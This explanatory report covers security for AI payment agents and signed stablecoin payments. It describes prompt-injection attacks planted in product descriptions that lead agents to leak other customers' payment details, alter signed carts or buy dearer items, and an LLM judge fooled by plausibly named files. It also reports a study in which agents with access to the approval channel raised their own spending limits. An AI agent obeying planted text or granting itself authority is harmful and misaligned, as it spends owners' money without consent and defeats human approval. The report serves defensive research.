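Sellers can exploit this gap through their product descriptions. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) planted three kinds of text in descriptions read by shopping agents that used the Gemini models specified in AP2's sample software. The first kind got the agent to retrieve another customer's payment details in 90% of attempts. In 56% of attempts, the second resulted in a validly signed cart that differed from what the customer had been shown. The third made a factual claim about stock or which product had replaced another, and led the agent to choose a more expensive item in 73.3% of attempts.

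The factual claim is the hardest to defend against, because it contains no instruction that a model could learn to ignore. It worked on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of two models from other companies, so training may help. But Louck and colleagues found that neither a model's price nor its vendor predicted resistance, so buyers have little basis for choosing a resistant model.

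Suppose the furniture maker asks its agent for a tin of varnish, and a shop offers one for $30 and another for $55. In its description of the $55 tin, the shop claims that the $30 tin is out of stock, so the agent buys the more expensive one. The shop does offer it at that price, its signature on the order is genuine, and the hashes match. Only a price limit in the mandate would stop the purchase.

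A mandate may not contain any limits. AP2's sample agent for purchases made while the user is present creates mandates without limits, and the accompanying software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent does set permitted payees and a price range. In both cases, a mandate cannot stop the agent from retrieving another customer's payment details, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to approve.

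Louck and colleagues propose a defence that ties each lookup to the customer's own session and compares each item in the cart with the listing the agent saw. It blocked the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. In the third attack, the cart matches the listing, so the defence can only ask the user to confirm spending that the original instruction did not authorise. These confirmations are unnecessary if the user states a budget at the start.

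Better signatures do not ensure that a request matches the owner's instruction. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) adds a single-use number to prevent anyone from reusing a mandate or moving it to another context. According to Louck and colleagues, this takes about 3.8 milliseconds, and the designers leave manipulation of the agent's reasoning as an open problem.

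An attacker may also influence the limits, because in AP2 the agent drafts the mandate. If the agent reads the false merchant's email first, it may list the false address as the permitted payee, and the director may sign limits that the attacker chose. The limits should therefore come from the director or from company records, before the agent reads anything from outside. For a stablecoin payment, some software must turn the mandate into the message that the wallet signs, and the owner has to trust that software too.

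### A language model as judge

If the director tells the agent to pay whatever is due in the inbox, she has specified neither a payment nor a limit on it, so each request has to be judged as it arrives. In Sambrook and Sovio's signer, a second language model makes the first judgment.

The judge receives the user's original instruction, which the signer recorded before the agent read anything. It also receives a short description of the requested action, with fields such as the file name, file size and the start of the file's hash. It does not receive the agent's explanation or the document, so text planted in either cannot influence it directly. It returns "approve", "block" or "unsure".

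To test the judge alone, Sambrook and Sovio switched off the commitment check and the requirement for human confirmation. They used compromised tools to direct the agent to sign the wrong file. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 30 runs per model in each condition.

| User's instruction | File the attacker wanted signed | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign `contract.txt` | `appendix_b.txt` | 90% and 90% | 0% and 0% |
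| Sign `contract.txt` | `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | 76.7% and 73.3% | 80.0% and 66.7% |
| No file named | `appendix_b.txt` | 63.3% (one model) | 66.7% |

The judge caught every attempt to substitute an unrelated file name. When the attacker chose a plausible name, the judge approved the wrong file in all 60 runs. The instruction named no file, so the judge had nothing to compare the request with. The remaining differences in the second row could be due to chance.

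A payment request has the same weakness. If the agent labels the false address "timber merchant, new account", the label fits an instruction to pay the timber merchant. The judge could detect the fraud if it had the merchant's real address from the company's records, but then simply comparing the two addresses would detect it more reliably.

The signer therefore does not rely on the judge's approval. If the owner has registered no commitment, a person must confirm the request even when the judge approves it. In a test of this rule, the agents were told to process an inbox, and the instruction named no document. The attack succeeded in 86.7% of unprotected runs on one model and 100% on the other, but never with the rule in force. The judge had approved all 264 signing requests, so human confirmation stopped every attack.

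No human took part in that test, however. The signer treated an unanswered request as a refusal, and in a test of legitimate tasks the software approved requests automatically. The result shows that the signer does not sign without an answer, but the test did not measure how often a person would spot the wrong document.

The guarantee depends on the commitment when there is one, and otherwise on the person. Sambrook and Sovio say it would hold without the judge, which is there to reject clumsy attacks before they reach a person. The judge adds about a second to each request. With twenty agents making requests at once, the average wait was almost 24 seconds, because the single judge handled them one at a time. That is slow for an agent that pays for web requests, but acceptable for one that pays invoices.

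### Approval by a person

A person's approval protects the owner only if the agent cannot give that approval itself. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) examines this formally. In its model, the agent has taken over the person's computer, and an honest service must decide whether the person approved an action. For the furniture maker, that service is the signer.

One study proves that no approval method is secure if all communication between the person and the service passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent can see everything the person sees, so it can work out what she would send to approve a request and send it itself. The service receives the same message either way. A password helps only until she types it on that computer. In the study's experiments, most of the models raised their own spending limits in at least one run when they had access to the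 approval channel.

The person therefore needs a trusted device that the agent cannot reach. The device must be able either to show her something the agent cannot read or to receive something from her that the agent cannot fake. It must also have a connection to the service on which the agent either cannot read what the service sends or cannot fake what the device sends. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary and that together they are sufficient.

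With the director's phone as the device, approval could work like this:

1. During setup, the phone creates a key pair, and its hardware certifies that the private key came from that phone. The signer stores the public key.
2. When a payment needs approval, the signer sends the payment to the phone.
3. The phone displays the payee, token and amount, and the director presses a button.
4. The phone signs the payment it displayed. The signer checks this signature against the payment it is about to sign.

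The messages can even pass through the agent's computer. If the agent changes the payment before it reaches the phone, the director sees the changed version, and her approval does not match the payment the signer holds. Without the certificate in step 1, the agent could register its own key and pose as the phone.

Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that common authentication methods, including authenticator apps and hardware wallets, do not meet the requirements. The code in a typical authenticator app, for example, does not depend on the payment, so an agent that obtains the code for one payment can use it for another. Their prototype, Countersign, runs on ordinary Android phones and iPhones, and its core needs only about 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app. Countersign works only if the agent cannot press the button, so a director who lets her agent control the phone loses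 the protection.

The phone must also generate its display from the actual message, not from the agent's description of it. Bybit's signers approved a transfer that looked normal on a website, but their wallets received a different transaction. AP2's ban on language models in the trusted surface does not fully prevent such a mismatch, because an agent that has taken over a computer can alter ordinary software on it.

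An accurate display may still be hard to understand. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that some stablecoin payments have to go through a forwarding contract, which the wallet then names as the payee instead of the merchant. The signing software has to show the director the merchant named in the mandate and make sure that the message it signs commits to that merchant.

Even a clear display shows the director only that $4,200 will go to an address the company has never paid. To find out whether the merchant changed its address, she has to call the merchant on a number from the company's old records, not one from the email. She is more likely to do this if she gets few requests. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype does not limit how many requests reach her, but commitments can reduce the number. If eighteen of the day's twenty invoices match orders that the company registered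 in advance, she has only two to check.

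## What a signed payment lets its holder do

A signer cannot take back a signature, and anyone who obtains it can use it, including the agent, the merchant or a thief who finds it in a log. This matters less for a plain transfer, because the signed message specifies one payment to one address. But agents also request signatures on other messages, such as one that permits a merchant to collect money later. The signer then has to assess every transfer the message would permit, not just the payment the agent requested the signature for.

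### Paying a web server

Many of these objects come from x402, a protocol that Coinbase started for agents that buy data or computing over the web. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Mao and colleagues, x402 had early adopters but was not yet a standard in early 2026. A purchase works like this:

1. The agent requests something from a merchant's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment requirements, which include the blockchain, the token, the amount and the payee's address.
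3. The agent gets a signed payment from its signer and sends it to the server.
4. The server usually passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the ledger.
5. The server delivers what the agent bought.

Cloudflare notes that the facilitator does not hold funds. But the facilitator, the agent and the merchant all hold the signed payment, so an attacker who controls any of them can use whatever authority the payment carries.

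### A permit for 25 USDC

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who tells an agent to get a coffee subscription from one shop by Friday, spending at most 25 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) on the Base blockchain. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that names the shop's address, 25 USDC, the USDC contract on Base and a Friday deadline. Every field matches the buyer's instruction.

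A permit does not pay anyone. Lundfall (2020), in *ERC-2612*, defines it as a signed message that sets an allowance, which is a standing right for a named spender to move tokens out of the owner's account. Collecting the money takes two steps:

1. Someone submits the permit to the token's contract, which checks the signature and records the allowance. Any address may do this.
2. The spender calls the contract's `transferFrom` function and chooses an amount, up to the allowance, and a recipient.

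The deadline applies only to the first step, submitting the permit. If the shop submits the permit on Thursday and does not collect the money, the allowance remains after Friday. A thief who steals the shop's key a month later can send the buyer's 25 USDC to himself. If the buyer had paid the shop directly, the same thief could have taken only the shop's money.

Fields with the same name can set different limits in different contracts. Lundfall mentions two older tokens, Dai and Stake, whose permit functions take the same fields, including one called `expiry`. In Dai, `expiry` limits when someone can submit the permit, while in Stake it limits when the spender can use the allowance. A signer has to know the contract's code to tell which limit applies.

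Ethereum's *ERC-8255*, a proposed standard, would make most allowances expire after a maximum period set by each token. It also tells wallets to distinguish the permit's deadline from the allowance's expiry. Expiry would shorten the risk but not remove it. With a maximum of one day, the shop could still submit the permit on Friday evening and send the money to any address on Saturday.

### Authority closure

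You and colleagues define what the signer should check. Their mandate *M* has five parts:

- a blockchain *c*
- an asset *a*
- a finite set *Y* of payee addresses
- a cap κ on the total amount
- a time window from *t*₀ to *t*₁

The mandate allows a sequence of transfers out of the owner's account if every transfer is on *c*, in *a*, to an address in *Y* and within the window, and the amounts add up to at most κ. ⟦*M*⟧ is the set of all such sequences. For the coffee, *Y* contains only the shop's address, κ is 25 USDC and *t*₁ is Friday.

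The authority closure of a signed object σ, written Auth(σ), is the set of all transfer sequences that an attacker could cause with σ and none of the owner's other signatures. The attacker may control the agent, the merchant, the facilitator and the spender. He chooses when to submit the object, and he may try to reuse it or split the amount. He cannot steal the owner's key, and the contracts behave as their code specifies. The object refines the mandate if

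Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦*M*⟧

This condition means that the attacker can use the object only in ways the owner approved. The coffee permit fails it because Auth(σ) includes a transfer of 25 USDC to the thief a month later. The thief is not in *Y*, and the date is after *t*₁.

Refinement does not guarantee that the payment arrives. A facilitator that never submits it causes no transfer at all, which every mandate allows.

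### Recipient, amount and time

To refine a mandate of this kind, an object must limit the recipient, the total and the time of execution. If it leaves the recipient open, the attacker can name his own address. If it leaves the total open, he can repeat or enlarge the transfers until they exceed κ, provided the account holds that much. If it leaves the time open, he can wait until after *t*₁. Each of these adds a forbidden sequence to Auth(σ).

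Conversely, if every possible recipient is in *Y*, the total cannot exceed κ, every possible transfer falls within the window, and the chain and asset are right, then every sequence the attacker can cause meets the mandate's conditions. These limits can come from the signed fields or from the code of the contract that carries out the payment.

| Signed object | Recipient | Total amount | Time of execution |
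|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | fixed | fixed | open until the ledger executes it |
| Approval | open | capped, unless unlimited | open |
| EIP-2612 permit | open | capped, unless unlimited | open |
| ERC-3009 authorisation | fixed | fixed | limited |
| Permit2 signature without a witness | open | capped | limited |
| Permit2 signature with a witness | fixed, if the spender's code obeys the witness | capped | limited |
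| ERC-7710 delegation | depends on its conditions | depends on its conditions | depends on its conditions |

**Direct transfers.** An ordinary transfer has no expiry date. You et al. count it as safe only by assuming that it executes as soon as the owner signs it. On a real network it can wait in a queue, and an agent that receives the signed transaction can keep it for weeks. It stays valid until the account uses its running number for something else. You et al. therefore advise wallets to refuse ordinary transfers when the mandate has a deadline. For the furniture maker, the worst result of a delayed $4,200 transfer to the real timber merchant is a late payment, which is much less serious than a signed payment with an open recipient.

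An approval is a transaction that creates the same kind of allowance as a permit, but it has no deadline for submission.

**ERC-3009 authorisations.** Ethereum's ERC-3009 defines a signed message that contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the earliest and latest times the payment can be made, and a random number that works only once. The token's contract moves exactly that amount to that payee. USDC supports this format, which suits the coffee purchase.

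The random number lets an agent have several payments under way at once, but it makes retries risky. If the first payment seems to fail and the agent gets a second signature, both authorisations are valid, and someone who holds both can make the buyer pay 50 USDC. The two together do not refine the mandate, even though each does alone. The signer therefore has to count the first 25 USDC as spent when it signs, as it does for a daily limit.

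Permit2 is a contract from Uniswap, the company behind a large token exchange. A token owner approves the contract once, usually for an unlimited amount, and then signs a message for each payment. Uniswap's *Signature Transfer* shows that the signed message sets the token, the maximum amount and a deadline, but the spender chooses the recipient when calling the contract.

A witness is extra data that the owner signs with the permit, such as the shop's address. Permit2 checks that the signature covers the witness, but the spender's code determines what the witness means. x402's settlement contract pays the address in the witness. A look-alike contract could accept the same witness and pay someone else, so the signer needs a list of settlement contracts whose code it trusts.

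The one-time approval of Permit2 can cover an account's entire balance of a token. The approval alone doesn't permit a transfer, because Permit2 moves tokens only with a further signature. But once the approval is in place, a careless Permit2 signature is enough to lose money.

An ERC-7710 delegation lets another party act for a smart account, subject to conditions called caveats. Without caveats, that party can do anything. A safe payment needs a cap, a fixed recipient and a time limit. If the delegation fixes the recipient but permits the `approve` function, the shop being paid can give itself an allowance and then send the money anywhere. A limit of $5 a day permits $35 over a seven-day mandate, even if the owner approved only $25 in total.

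An owner who trusts the shop may find this test too strict, since the shop can send its money wherever it likes after a normal payment. You et al. therefore also use a relaxed test, which counts a transfer as paying the shop if the shop itself chose the recipient. A Permit2 signature that names the shop as spender can then pass. Approvals and permits still fail because their allowances do not expire. The relaxed test leaves the owner exposed if someone steals the shop's key while a signature is still usable.

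### Why common checks fail

Many wallets show the payee, amount, token, chain and expiry date, which a signer can compare with the mandate. The coffee permit passes that comparison. A clearer display would instead describe what the permit allows. You et al. suggest "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". That is slightly too broad, since anyone can submit the permit but only someone who controls the shop's address can spend the allowance.

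A facilitator also checks each x402 payment, but against the merchant's requirements rather than the owner's mandate, which it never sees. Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* explains that the merchant's server sends the facilitator the signed payment together with the requirements the merchant advertised. The check shows the merchant whether the agent has paid what was asked. A payment that matches the requirements therefore passes even if a dishonest merchant has asked for ten times the agreed price or put in a different address.

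Simulation runs only one sequence from the authority closure. For the coffee permit, it shows a new allowance and no money moving. For an authorisation that remains valid too long, it shows a correct payment made today. These results are accurate, unlike in cases of state drift, but simulation doesn't show what another person could later do with the same signed object.

An agent can also request a signature for the wrong amount. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, while many other tokens divide each coin into 10¹⁸ parts. An agent that treats USDC like one of those tokens asks for 10¹² times too much. An ERC-3009 authorisation for that amount fails because the account cannot cover it, but the same mistake in an approval could cost the furniture maker its full $200,000. The mistake is also dangerous in x402's "upto" scheme, which lets the facilitator choose the charge. Fireblocks' *x402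 facilitator integration* warns that this scheme has "no protocol-level cap below the signed maximum".

### The Closure checker

Closure, a program by You et al., applies their definition before the wallet signs. It has a rule for each of 13 types of object, based on the code of the contract that will execute the object. From the complete request, Closure works out the chain, the asset, the possible recipients, the largest total and the time window, and compares them with the mandate. If the object names a spender or contract that Closure does not recognize, it assumes the worst case and refuses. A decision takes a few microseconds.

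To test it, they generated 2,130 objects, some correct and some with faults such as a look-alike payee, a wrong unit or a missing condition. They ran 62,979 short attack programs against the objects on a local copy of a blockchain. The tests used the source code of Permit2, x402's settlement contracts and MetaMask's delegation contracts, with a few substitutions. A program could, for example, submit a permit immediately, wait 30 days and then spend the allowance. Of the 2,130 objects, 1,680 allowed at least one program to make a forbidden transfer.

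| Check | Objects accepted out of the 1,680 with a violation |
|---|---|
| Simulating the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulation that also rejects new or leftover allowances | 630 |
| Comparing the displayed payee, amount, token and chain | 570 |
| The same comparison plus the expiry date | 295 |
| Address allowlist that also compares amount, token and chain | 646 |
| Only types that can be safe, plus the field and expiry check | 175 |
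| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 objects that had no violation. The facilitator's check applied to 780 of the faulty objects. It accepted 120 of them when its requirements came from the owner's mandate and 690 when the merchant wrote the requirements.

The field-and-expiry check and the allowlist both accepted 265 of the faulty objects, which vary a lot in severity. In 90 cases, the spender could choose the recipient, as with the coffee permit. Another 30 were retries that could pay twice. In 90 more, the right payee could collect before the mandate began. The remaining 55 exceeded the cap by only a few of the token's smallest units.

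The owner can therefore remove most of the danger with a simpler rule that accepts only the types that can be safe and compares their fields. The 175 faulty objects that got past this rule were the early payments, the tiny excesses and the retries. But the rule also refuses some legitimate requests, including the one-time approvals of Permit2 that x402 requires for some purchases.

The perfect score needs some caution, because You and colleagues wrote both the checker and the attack programs. If they had overlooked an attack, both could have missed it. They took two steps to offset this:

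- They ran a fuzzer, a tool that composes its own sequences of actions, on 71 of the objects. It found violations in 49 of the 56 faulty ones and in none of the others. The seven it missed needed exact timing, an exact amount or a particular order of steps.
- They weakened Closure's rules one at a time, in 22 ways, to see whether the tests would notice. The tests detected 21 of the changes, and the last one made no practical difference.

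The fuzzer still used the same code as the attack programs for submitting objects and spending allowances, so it was not fully independent. During development, You and colleagues traced every disagreement between Closure and the attack programs to a fault in the test software and corrected it, so the final agreement did not come from a blind test. They also proved that Closure's rules are sound, but the proof assumes that Closure's list of trusted contracts is right and that direct transfers execute immediately.

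They then tried Closure with the standard x402 client in two local checkouts. The buyer had approved up to 25 USDC for one shop, and the correct purchases went through. When the shop in one checkout then asked for 26 USDC, Closure stopped the payment. The client's own limit of 40 USDC and the account balance of 75 USDC would both have allowed it.

Nobody has measured how often real agents request faulty objects. Closure also depends on trusted software to translate the merchant name and dollar amount in an AP2 mandate into the right address and token.

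### What deployed payments leave open

An ERC-3009 authorisation can pass Closure and still be misused, because the mandate in Closure's definition does not cover which order the payment is for or who may submit it. *Signed but Unbound*, by You and colleagues, covers both. It tests 12 ways of authorising a single payment against nine kinds of violation, using contract code copied from Base. All 31,800 attack attempts turned out as the paper's analysis of the contracts had predicted.

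The usual x402 authorisation fixed the payee, the amount and the expiry date in every trial. It did not fix the order or the submitter, and all 300 attempts to exploit each gap succeeded. An attacker cannot redirect the money, but he can do other damage:

- He can submit the payment before the facilitator does. The facilitator's own attempt then fails, and the merchant may treat a paid order as unpaid.
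- He can hold the payment back and submit it just before it expires.
- He can present one payment for two orders at the same price, if the merchant checks only the payee and the amount.

You and colleagues also sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations that people or programs had used on Base between May and November 2026. At least 98.7% were of a kind that any holder could submit. The typical payment was about half a cent, so most of these authorisations put little money at risk. They typically had about five minutes left before expiry when submitted, although 0.6% had more than 30 days. The sample does not measure how many payments went wrong, and it leaves out unused authorisations because the ledger does not record them.

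Confusion between orders could be common. In 20-second samples, 40.1% of the authorisations overlapped with another that had the same payer, payee and amount. A merchant can tell them apart by recording the single-use number that came with each order. The payer's software can also calculate that number by hashing the order's terms, so the merchant can check it. This stopped all 300 attacks on the order and used no extra gas.

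Limiting who may submit the payment is harder. ERC-3009 has a second version of its transfer that only the payee can submit, so if a facilitator submits payments for a merchant with an ordinary account, the money has to pass through a forwarding contract. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol works this way and also ties the payment to its terms. It stopped all nine kinds of attack but accounted for only 0.5% of the sampled payments.

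MandateLock, a smaller forwarding contract by You and colleagues, handles payments that need no escrow or refunds. It rejected all 10,800 attempts to settle a payment with altered terms. On Base, it raised the network fee from about $0.00072 to $0.00090. That raises the fee from 13% to 16% of a typical half-cent payment, but the increase would be negligible on the furniture maker's $4,200 invoice.
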